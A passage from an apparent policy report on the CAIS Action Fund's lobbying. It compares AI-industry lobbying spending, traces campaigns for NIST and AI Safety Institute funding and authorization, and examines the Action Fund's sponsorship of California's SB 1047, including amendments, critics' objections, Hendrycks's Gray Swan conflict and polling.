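The center's spending in 2024 is less certain. Legis1 gives a total of $483,720 since December 2023 on one page and $531,720 since 2024 on the other. These totals conflict, since the shorter period can't have the higher spending, and Legis1 also attributes the larger sum to a single lobbyist's filings. Subtracting the spending for other periods leaves about $300,000 to $380,000 for 2024. Even that range may be too high, because Legis1 lists more filings than there were quarters and may have counted the same spending twice when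 reports were amended.

Some AI companies spent more than the Action Fund in these years. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* put OpenAI's lobbying at $380,000 in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024, though the 2024 figure may not cover the full year. Anthropic expected to spend $500,000 in 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had just hired its first in-house lobbyist and gone from three outside lobbyists to five. The Canadian AI company Cohere spent $70,000 in 2023 and budgeted $120,000 for 2024, less than the Action Fund in both years.

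| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | $80,000 | $270,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | close to $100,000 (last quarter) | roughly $300,000 to $380,000 |
| Cohere | $70,000 | $120,000 (budget) |
| Mozilla Foundation | $120,000 | not available |
| Anthropic | not available | $500,000 (forecast) |
| OpenAI | $380,000 | $1,130,000 (possibly part of the year) |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | more than $10 million each | not available |

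On these figures, OpenAI spent a little over four times as much as the Action Fund in 2024, or about 2.3 times as much if the Action Fund's true total was $490,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI also used outside firms and its total could contain the same kind of double counting.

The large technology companies spent far more, but they also lobby on taxes, antitrust, privacy and government contracts, and their totals don't show how much went to AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, told TIME that the figures probably understate what these companies spend to influence lawmakers, because much of that work falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. OpenAI's global affairs department, for example, had 35 people in 2024, most of whom didn't need to register as lobbyists. The department was almost nine times the size of the Action Fund's entire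 staff.

The gap has probably widened since. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for some of the biggest increases. The Action Fund paid Michael Best $110,000 that year, less than a thousandth of the total.

*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported that AI-related lobbying brought in more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet the earlier Bloomberg article gives $37.2 million for the fourth quarter and calls it a record. Both articles show strong growth, but they must have counted differently, so their totals don't form a single series. Spending by the major AI companies jumped again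 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

The number of lobbyists follows a similar pattern to spending. *Generative Influence*, a study of lobbying through 2025 by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Microsoft had 63 lobbyists working on AI issues, Meta 55 and Amazon 48. Companies and their trade groups made up 91 of the top 100 organizations by number of lobbyists. The study's broad definition included anyone whose filings mentioned data centers or autonomous vehicles, but 90% of the lobbyists it found for 2025 had filings that mentioned AI itself.

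Other groups also lobbied for measures the Action Fund supported. In January 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI Action, another advocacy group, filed a lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 that listed the Chip Security Act and six other bills. A lobbying report signed by Jeffrey H. Starr in April 2026 included the same act, along with funding for CAISI. It listed the same six lobbyists, one of them a former congressman, under all four of its issue areas, so it doesn't show which lobbyist worked on which issue. Because several groups pressed for the same measures, the disclosures can't show which of them changed a vote.

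The spending totals also don't show which side a company was on. In 2024 OpenAI, the biggest spender among the new AI companies, publicly supported a Senate bill to authorize an AI safety institute. Authorizing the institute was also one of the Action Fund's main goals in Washington.

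## The campaign for NIST and AI safety institute funding

One of the Action Fund's earliest federal goals was funding for the AI Safety Institute, the office at NIST that tests advanced AI models. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the new institute in fiscal 2024, and CAIS credits the Action Fund with helping to secure the money. The limit was still $10 million in fiscal 2026, and in mid-2026 the office still had no statutory basis.

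### How a funding request moves through Congress

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. The annual act that funds NIST also funds the rest of the Commerce Department, including the Census Bureau and the patent office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

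The process starts with the administration's budget request, which normally reaches Congress early in the calendar year. An outside group can urge the agency or the White House to include an item, but most of this happens in private.

Members of Congress then write to the appropriations committees to ask for particular sums. This is the easiest point for a small lobby to act. Its staff can suggest the request, draft the letter and look for members of both parties to sign it, without signing it themselves. Advocacy groups also send open letters under their own names at this stage.

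Next, a subcommittee in each chamber writes a spending bill. The full committee publishes a report alongside the bill, such as the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* for fiscal 2026, with more detailed instructions to agencies on how to use the money. Because the bill can cover all of an agency's research with one figure, a lobbyist may care more about a sentence in the report than about the bill.

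Finally, the two chambers negotiate one act and a joint explanatory statement. Directions in the earlier reports still apply unless the final agreement changes them, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), a guide from a group of social science associations. A direction that a lobbyist gets into a report in the summer can therefore remain in effect without further lobbying.

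AISI's $10 million came from the explanatory statement for fiscal 2024. The *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024) gave that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a report from House and Senate negotiators. Agencies normally follow the directions in such statements, although they are less binding than the text of the act.

When Congress can't agree on a new appropriations act, it can pass a continuing resolution, which roughly extends the previous year's funding. Requests for new funding usually fail in those years, even if many people signed letters supporting them.

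### Requests and results by year

| Fiscal year | Request | Part played by CAIS or the Action Fund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million for AISI | The Action Fund organized a letter from members of Congress, according to CAIS | Up to $10 million for AISI |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | CAIS co-led and signed the groups' letter | Congress extended the 2024 arrangement |
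| 2026 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | Neither signed | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI |
| 2027 | The 2026 amounts or more | The Action Fund signed | not available |

The administration sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget request months before the Commerce Department announced AISI in November 2023, so the request included no funding for the institute and members of Congress had to add it.

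On 5 January 2024, two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, sent a letter asking the leaders of the Senate subcommittee for $10 million. They wrote that NIST would use the money to hire experts in evaluating AI models and in red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and to pay for joint research and a consortium linking the institute to industry (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). Three Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked for the same amount on 22 February (Office of Representative Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

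The House members had asked for an additional $10 million for the institute. MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* reported that NIST could spend "up to" $10 million on it, but that NIST's total budget fell from $1.65 billion to $1.46 billion. In practice, NIST had to fund a new institute from a smaller budget.

In their letter of 23 April 2024, the groups asked Congress for much more: the full additional $47.7 million that NIST had requested for AI research, standards and testing. CAIS led the letter with four other organizations: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group; BSA, a software trade association; the Federation of American Scientists; and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. More than 80 organizations signed, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.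 The copy published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) also includes a complaint that NIST's buildings were decaying and that researchers had to rely on makeshift repairs.

The money was for NIST's AI work in general. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) said the administration proposed $50 million for AISI itself. The two figures are close, so they probably refer to the same money. If so, the Center for AI Policy may have overstated the institute's share.

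The letter lists the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as a signer, but not the Action Fund. Hendrycks said in a press release that CAIS was "proud to co-lead this letter" (reproduced in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2024). Yet CAIS wrote in its review of the year that the Action Fund had "organized and co-led" it (Center for AI Safety, 2024).

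Both accounts could be true if the Action Fund's staff did the work and CAIS, which is better known, signed the letter. CAIS's share of the cost would have counted against its lobbying limit, but signing a letter costs very little. Three later letters about NIST, from July 2024, October 2024 and April 2026, carry the Action Fund's name and not CAIS's, as one would expect when a charity has set up a separate body to lobby.

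The request failed. More than three months into fiscal 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) urged the House and Senate to fund the request in their final bill. In March 2025, Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the year instead of a new bill. The resolution again allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on AISI and left NIST's overall budget cut in place.

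Advocacy groups tried again on 15 May 2025 with a letter to each chamber. They repeated the $47.7 million figure because NIST had not yet submitted its request for fiscal 2026. The Senate letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) and the House letter (Public Knowledge, 2025) have the same 24 signers, who include neither CAIS nor the Action Fund. The two groups' absence shows little, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2024, didn't sign in 2025 either.

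That year the Trump administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST. MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion. The final act, from January 2026, gave NIST $1.847 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The size of the increase is unclear because MeriTalk's figures imply that NIST had about $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025, whereas Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* gives an increase of $392 million, which implies about $1.46 billion. The two sources must be counting different things, but on either count NIST did far better than the administration had proposed.

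The explanatory statement set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the office that tests the most advanced models. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI, the same one as in 2024.

The Action Fund returned to the coalition for fiscal 2027. On 21 April 2026, it and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to maintain funding for NIST and CAISI, and preferably to raise it. They gave no target (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), so almost any increase would count as a success. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were not in this smaller group.

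### Who can claim the $10 million

CAIS made its strongest claim for the Action Fund in its 2024 review, where it wrote that the Action Fund had won the first $10 million by organizing "a separate bipartisan congressional letter". CAIS didn't say whether it meant the Senate letter or the House letter, and either would fit that description. The members of Congress didn't name any outside group in either letter, but they rarely do, so the omission is no evidence against the claim.

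The timing makes it plausible. The senators dated their letter January but wrote that the British AI safety summit, held in November, had taken place "last month", so the text was probably drafted in December. By then the Action Fund had registered to lobby and hired Krovi, who specialized in appropriations.

Others also claimed credit for the funding. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented it as an answer to his own call for balancing innovation with safety in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The four senators pointed to their letter when they welcomed the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Their letter detailed how NIST expected to spend $10 million, which suggests that somebody had discussed the sum with NIST.

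If the Action Fund did tip the decision, it did so at little cost, since its total spending in 2023 was about 1.4% of the $10 million. But the only direct evidence for its role is a sentence from its sister organization. The Center for AI Safety (2023) mentioned neither the Action Fund nor the request in its review of the previous year, although Congress had not yet decided on the money. Neither review supports the further claim that the Action Fund made 15 proposals for defense and spending bills.

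The open letters are even weaker evidence of what any one signatory achieved. An appropriator would almost certainly treat a letter from 80 organizations the same way if it came from 79.

Comparing the years doesn't show whether the campaign had an effect. NIST got no increase after CAIS co-led a letter with more than 80 signers, and got a large one after a letter with 24 signers that CAIS and the Action Fund didn't join. Control of Congress and the White House had changed in between, so the difference doesn't show that their support does harm. The failed request could also have done some good if it made appropriators less willing to take away the $10 million AISI already had.

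Organizing a letter involves more influence than signing one, because the organizer chooses what to ask for and recruits the signatories. A draft, an email or an account from a congressional aide could confirm that the Action Fund played this role in early 2024.

### The attempt to give AISI a basis in law

AISI's funding had to be won again every year, which left its future precarious, so its supporters also sought an authorization from Congress. The Action Fund signed the July 2024 letter to the responsible committees (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*).

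On 21 October, more than 60 organizations sent a second letter to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking Congress to authorize AISI before its term ended in January. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the letter (ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). The Action Fund signed it, but CAIS did not. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, ARI president Brad Carson called authorization the "single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass that year.

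Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the October letter. They had little to fear from the institute, because it would do research, test models before release and help develop voluntary standards. The Action Fund could agree with them about AISI without agreeing about binding rules. The broad coalition probably made the request look safe to both parties.

Cantwell and Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate, and Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. All four had already signed letters asking for AISI's first $10 million, so the coalition's remaining task was to persuade party leaders to give the bills floor time.

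The House Science Committee approved its bill on 11 September 2024. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eleven endorsers, including Google, OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy, but not the Action Fund. The Action Fund may have had doubts about this version, or the committee may not have asked for its endorsement. Congress passed neither bill.

### CAISI's money and powers in 2026

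CAISI had about $15 million for the year in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. The loan may be the same award that AISI won from the fund in July 2024, which GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund Announces Investments in Nuclear Safety and AI Governance* (2024) reported. Britain's equivalent institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

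The AI Security and Innovation Act, one of two proposals by House members to put CAISI into law, would write the office's existing duties into statute and authorize $20 million. The House Science Committee took it up in late June 2026. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but $20 million was the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and a House rule bars bills from exceeding it.

The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. It would also take CAISI out of NIST, keep it within the Commerce Department and let it license the organizations that audit AI models. The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Obernolte and his co-author, Lori Trahan, have tried to pass parts of it separately. Even if they succeed, appropriators would have to provide the $100 million.

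More money would help CAISI test more models, but neither AI companies nor other federal agencies would have to act on the results. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Although a statute would make the office harder to close or sideline, the Action Fund's April 2026 letter asked only for money.

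### The proposal to turn AISI toward export controls

In March 2025, the Action Fund recommended "potentially repositioning the AI Safety Institute to focus on export control enforcement" as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It also proposed ways to track exported chips. Its summary of the submission, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, doesn't explain who would test AI models if the institute concentrated on exports.

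There was a reasonable case for the idea. The Commerce Department already licenses chip exports, and AISI had technical staff who could help check whether a chip's security features worked. A role in keeping advanced chips away from China might also have given Republicans a reason to keep the institute.

But the proposal doesn't fit well with the argument CAIS and the Action Fund had supported a year earlier. The April 2024 letter presented NIST as "a trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. Companies let such a body examine their models voluntarily, and they would probably be more guarded with an office that could also investigate their sales. The chipmakers AMD, Intel and Samsung signed the October 2024 letter for a research and testing institute, but they would have had obvious reasons not to sign one for an export enforcement office. An office with $10 million would also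 struggle to do both testing and export enforcement well.

A narrower proposal would have been easier to defend. NIST develops measurement methods, so AISI could have tested ways of locating chips and left enforcement to the bureau that issues the licenses. The Action Fund's wording went further, although "potentially" suggests it was raising an idea, not starting a campaign.

The institute kept testing models after it was renamed CAISI in 2025. Some lawmakers have since discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. They aim to give CAISI more independence or expertise, whereas the Action Fund's suggestion would have given it other work.

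The Action Fund again supported funding for measuring and testing AI systems when it signed the April 2026 letter. But such funding seems to have become a secondary cause, since the four policy priorities the Action Fund listed in July 2026 did not include funding for NIST or CAISI.

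## Sponsoring California's SB 1047

The Action Fund helped write SB 1047, a California bill that would have legally required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In Washington, by contrast, the Action Fund mostly sought money for an office whose tests AI companies could decline.

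### What a sponsor does in Sacramento

A bill's sponsor in California, unlike one in Congress, is usually an outside person or group that "developed a piece of legislation" and argues for it, according to the official glossary quoted in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024). *Definitions of Common Terms* (California Board of Psychology, 2018) has nearly the same wording. Sponsors can draft text, find witnesses and negotiate with opponents, but they have no vote, and the bill's author in the legislature can reject their suggestions.

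SB 1047 started more with the legislator than with its sponsor, though sponsors normally bring the idea for a bill. State senator Scott Wiener became interested in AI risk at discussion evenings in San Francisco. In September 2023 he published SB 294, an "intent bill" that outlined a plan without full legal text and couldn't advance that year. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described a framework with safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on big cloud customers and a public computing cluster. Whether the rules applied to a model would depend on how much computing was used to train it.

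Wiener then looked for groups to turn the plan into a full bill, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. Calvin said Wiener approached the Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with economic power. All three became sponsors.

Wiener's contact with CAIS went back further. In *Emergency Pod*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin said that the Action Fund was created partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries and CAIS wanted a body that could do more direct policy work. Calvin overstated the law by adding that charities can't do such work, but his account is better evidence of why the Action Fund exists than the fact that it was formed two months after the extinction statement.

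It is less clear whether the Action Fund formed before or after Wiener sought its sponsorship. Calvin later told Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill, that the Action Fund formed after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". But he told 80,000 Hours that Wiener sought sponsors only after publishing SB 294, and by then the Action Fund was two months old. Wiener may have raised the idea informally before July and made a firm request in the autumn.

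### Who wrote the text

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called this technical advising and said Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Pirate Wires drew on the same podcast and concluded that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the Action Fund could have drafted much of the text while Wiener decided what to keep. But most of the main parts were already in an earlier bill, SB 294. Wiener's office said it had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, on SB 294, and didn't mention CAIS or the Action Fund. CAIS could still have advised on it privately.

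The evidence for Hendrycks's own role is weaker. The best press source is *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, in which Goldman (2024) wrote for Fortune that Hendrycks played "a big role in drafting" SB 1047, but gave no source. Pirate Wires reported that he posted a detailed explanation of the provisions soon after Wiener introduced the bill, which shows that he knew the text well but not that he wrote it. Even the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, only imagined that CAIS had provided technical expertise. Hendrycks very probably helped shape the bill. None of these sources connects him with a particular clause, but drafts or emails from Wiener's office could.

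The other sponsors, Economic Security and Encode Justice, had their own interests. Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, but when Wiener's office announced SB 294, it traced the idea to a Stanford proposal. Economic Security also argued for rules on cloud pricing, because three companies controlled access to most of the computing that small developers needed. Encode Justice brought in young activists and, late in the campaign, more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

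### The Action Fund's campaign

The Action Fund worked publicly for the bill from the day Wiener introduced it in February 2024, when Calvin supplied a statement for the announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The sponsors wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee before its hearing on 2 April. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) correctly listed the Action Fund as a sponsor, but attributed the Action Fund's letter to "the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill". The letter quoted the extinction statement and a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that developers now needed to check new models carefully for the ability to replicate themselves.

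By then 38 other organizations supported the bill and nine opposed it. Many of the supporters were AI safety groups or small technology companies, while the opponents were mostly trade associations, such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Larger organizations later backed the bill, including the service workers' union SEIU.

Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July. According to Pirate Wires, the Action Fund also did some grassroots lobbying, paying for a web page to encourage visitors to contact their state legislators. Calvin did most of the public explaining, in podcasts, press interviews and a written guide to the amendments.

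### How the bill worked

The version before the Judiciary Committee in April 2024 applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or likely to perform as well as those. The catastrophic harms it listed were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage; equally costly crimes that a model committed on its own; and threats of comparable severity.

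Before training a covered model, its developer had to decide whether it could rule out such capabilities. A developer that could do so certified this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise it had to do the following:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- build in a way to shut it down completely
- write and follow a safety and security protocol, including a testing plan
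- test the model after training
- hold back the model if an unreasonable risk remained
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

By August the bill required every developer of a covered model to have a safety plan and an annual audit by an outside firm. The April text had called for audits only "as appropriate".

The state attorney general would enforce the law. In the April version, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill would also bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

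The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut the work down in an emergency.

CalCompute would have given academics, startups and community groups access to computing for AI research. It had little to do with preventing catastrophes, but it gave these groups a reason to support the bill. Even the trade group Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, praised CalCompute.

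### Testing the compute threshold

The sponsors took the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the largest models at the time had used roughly 10^25. He expected models above the threshold in 2025, and thought developers couldn't know in advance what those models would be able to do.

His forecast was about right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. It estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26, well above the threshold.

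A later amendment added a second condition, that training must cost more than $100 million. Grok-3 would probably have met that too. Wiener's office estimated in February 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million. At that price, training Grok-3 would have cost more than $460 million. The price of computing would have had to fall by more than three quarters in a year to bring that below $100 million. So SB 1047 would probably have regulated xAI, which Hendrycks advised and which supported the bill.

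Calvin acknowledged that training cost is a crude measure of danger. He compared the threshold to a speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but makes the rule clear. He also granted that some dangerous models would fall below it, but argued that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, no California law would keep it from spreading, so the bill should concentrate on developers it could influence. The August text would also have let a state agency update the computing figure in the threshold.

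### The amendments

Wiener amended the bill several times. The largest set of changes came on 15 August 2024, and Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table includes these changes and the earlier cost condition.

| | Earlier text | Text in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs |
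| Developers who modify a covered model | No permanent threshold | Duties only if they spend at least $10 million on computing for it |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties | Available even if no one was harmed | Only after actual harm or an imminent threat |
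| Safety protocols | Sent to the state | Published with redactions |
| Rules for auditors | Nonbinding guidance | Binding regulations |
| Cloud and model prices | Uniform public price list | No requirement |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology | University of California |

Some of the changes responded to requests from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Anthropic doubted that California could build a good new regulator. Dropping the Frontier Model Division also saved money when the state had a large budget deficit. In April, committee staff had instead suggested giving the division a stronger role.

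The limit on penalties was probably the largest concession. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This is slightly overstated, since the state could still act against an imminent threat and seek an injunction, according to Calvin's overview. Still, a company that skipped its safety tests and caused no harm would have faced much less legal risk.

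Other changes strengthened the bill by requiring companies to publish their safety protocols and exposing auditors to penalties for knowingly misleading statements. Wiener told KQED that he wouldn't accept amendments that made the bill weak.

### What opponents said and how the sponsors replied

Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several prominent AI researchers and Representative Nancy Pelosi.

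An open model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and modify it. Opponents argued that companies would stop releasing such models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that even the threat of a lawsuit would discourage large companies from sharing software with smaller ones. Fei-Fei Li, another Stanford professor, warned that the shutdown requirement would destroy open development.

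The sponsors had a good answer to Li. Calvin pointed out that the August text exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule. He also said that Llama 405B, then Meta's latest open model, had probably cost well under $100 million to train, so people could keep using and modifying it. A developer would be responsible only if its model had materially helped someone cause the harm.

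Ng's objection is harder to answer, because anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its safeguards. Calvin called this a more complex matter on which critics could disagree in good faith. He thought that if Meta knew a future Llama model could easily attack critical infrastructure, and released it with a guardrail that someone could cheaply remove, Meta should bear some responsibility for the result. The bill would probably have discouraged such a release, and its sponsors wanted it to. They disagreed with opponents over whether the benefits of open release justified the risk.

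Critics thought terms such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague for a company to know how to comply. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Goldman (2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, objecting to "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim".

Calvin replied that "reasonable care" is an ordinary standard in negligence law, which already applies to AI companies. Under that standard, a developer whose model caused harm would be liable only if it had failed to take the precautions a reasonable person would take. He added that the perjury rule, while it lasted, had punished intentional lies, not honest mistakes.

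Opponents could fairly ask why California needed the bill if the duty already existed. Calvin answered that a statute would make the duty harder for companies to ignore. The bill would also have required plans and audits before any harm occurred. He sometimes made the bill sound like a smaller step than he believed it was. In the same interview, he called it "remarkably modest" and compared its importance with that of the European Union's AI Act.

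**Regulating models instead of uses.** Ng and Jeffries wanted laws against harmful applications, such as fake pornography or voice-cloning scams. Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, argued on The Cognitive Revolution that people can do dangerous things with electricity too, but no department regulates every use of it. He expected a central AI regulator to become a tool for industries seeking protection from competition, and doubted that hostile governments would pay attention to California law.

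Supporters replied that rules on use can't stop someone who intends to break the law. A terrorist who wants a biological weapon won't obey a ban on making one with AI, but the company that trains the model might make it less useful for that purpose. Wiener added that other California bills dealt with more immediate harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination. The sponsors' case was strong for deliberate mass harm, and the bill regulated little else. On foreign governments, it at least required developers to guard their models against theft. The August amendments met part of Ball's objection by removing the new regulator.

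**Competition.** In the earlier dispute over the Action Fund's donors, critics claimed that safety rules would protect large AI companies from small ones, and Chamber of Progress made much the same claim about SB 1047. The $100 million condition is a strong reply, because a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of training costs, or less than $10 million for a $100 million model. Three of the large companies that critics said the rules would protect opposed the bill. The bill could still have hurt smaller firms indirectly if Meta had stopped releasing its models, but this is the same as the objection about open models.

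Pelosi and others preferred federal rules. Calvin answered that California had acted on data privacy and green energy when Congress was stalled, and that Congress could take a very long time to act on AI.

### The dispute over Gray Swan

The most serious personal criticism of Hendrycks concerned Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. The company announced its public launch on 16 July 2024, two weeks after he had testified for a bill that would require developers to test and audit their models. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market he was helping to create, and might also gain influence over what counted as a safe model.

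Hendrycks replied the next day that the audits in SB 1047 would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan, much as an accounting firm checks financial records. He said Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that auditors would still need test results, and that developers might use Gray Swan's tools to produce them.

On 25 July, *Gray Swan's Statement on SB-1047 and Our Founding Team* (Gray Swan, 2024) announced that he would divest his entire stake in the company and remain as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and said its products wouldn't be designed to meet the audit requirements. Goldman also reported his promise to divest. Astral Codex Ten later wrote that he had given away about $20 million in equity, but that figure comes from an admirer, and there is no independent figure to compare it with.

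Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he held the stake. A law requiring safety testing could have increased demand for Gray Swan's products, whether or not the company did formal audits. He also promoted the bill for about five months before the company launched publicly, and few outsiders could have taken his interest into account during that time.

There is much less evidence that Hendrycks wrote the bill to make money. The April text didn't require outside audits, and the Future of Life Institute, which wasn't a sponsor, had publicly asked for them. Hendrycks also gave up the stake more than a month before the final votes. He took only $1 a year for advising xAI and later $12 a year for advising Scale AI, and said he held no equity through those roles.

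### The polls

Calvin said that the "vast majority of Californians" supported SB 1047. Most polls found majority support, but much of the polling came from groups that favored the bill or similar regulation.

| Poll in 2024 | Run or paid for by | People asked | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | 59% | 20% |
| Poll on Anthropic's proposed changes | AI Policy Institute | California voters | 65% | 25% |
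| Poll worded jointly with Dean Ball | AI Policy Institute | California voters | 62% | 25% |
| David Binder Research | not available | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not available |
| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | Registered voters nationwide | 80% | not available |
| Opponents' poll, August | Opponents of the bill | Likely California voters | 28% | 46% |

The AI Policy Institute advocates oversight of AI to prevent catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported the July result, and the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* gave a margin of error of 5.2 points. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reported that a later survey on Anthropic's changes found majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

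David Binder Research also found that 66% of voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety. The 77% figure for its poll appears in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). That group was affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, and its own poll asked Americans nationwide whether Newsom should sign the bill, so it is weak evidence of Californians' views.

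The opponents' poll is the least reliable. A forum post by sl8 (2024), *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, reproduces part of the question, which told people that "small startup companies" could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California. It then asked for their answer "given everything you just read". A small startup could have owed such a fine only if it had spent more than $100 million on a model. On a more neutral question in the same poll, 51% preferred to handle AI safety at the federal level and 25% at the state level.

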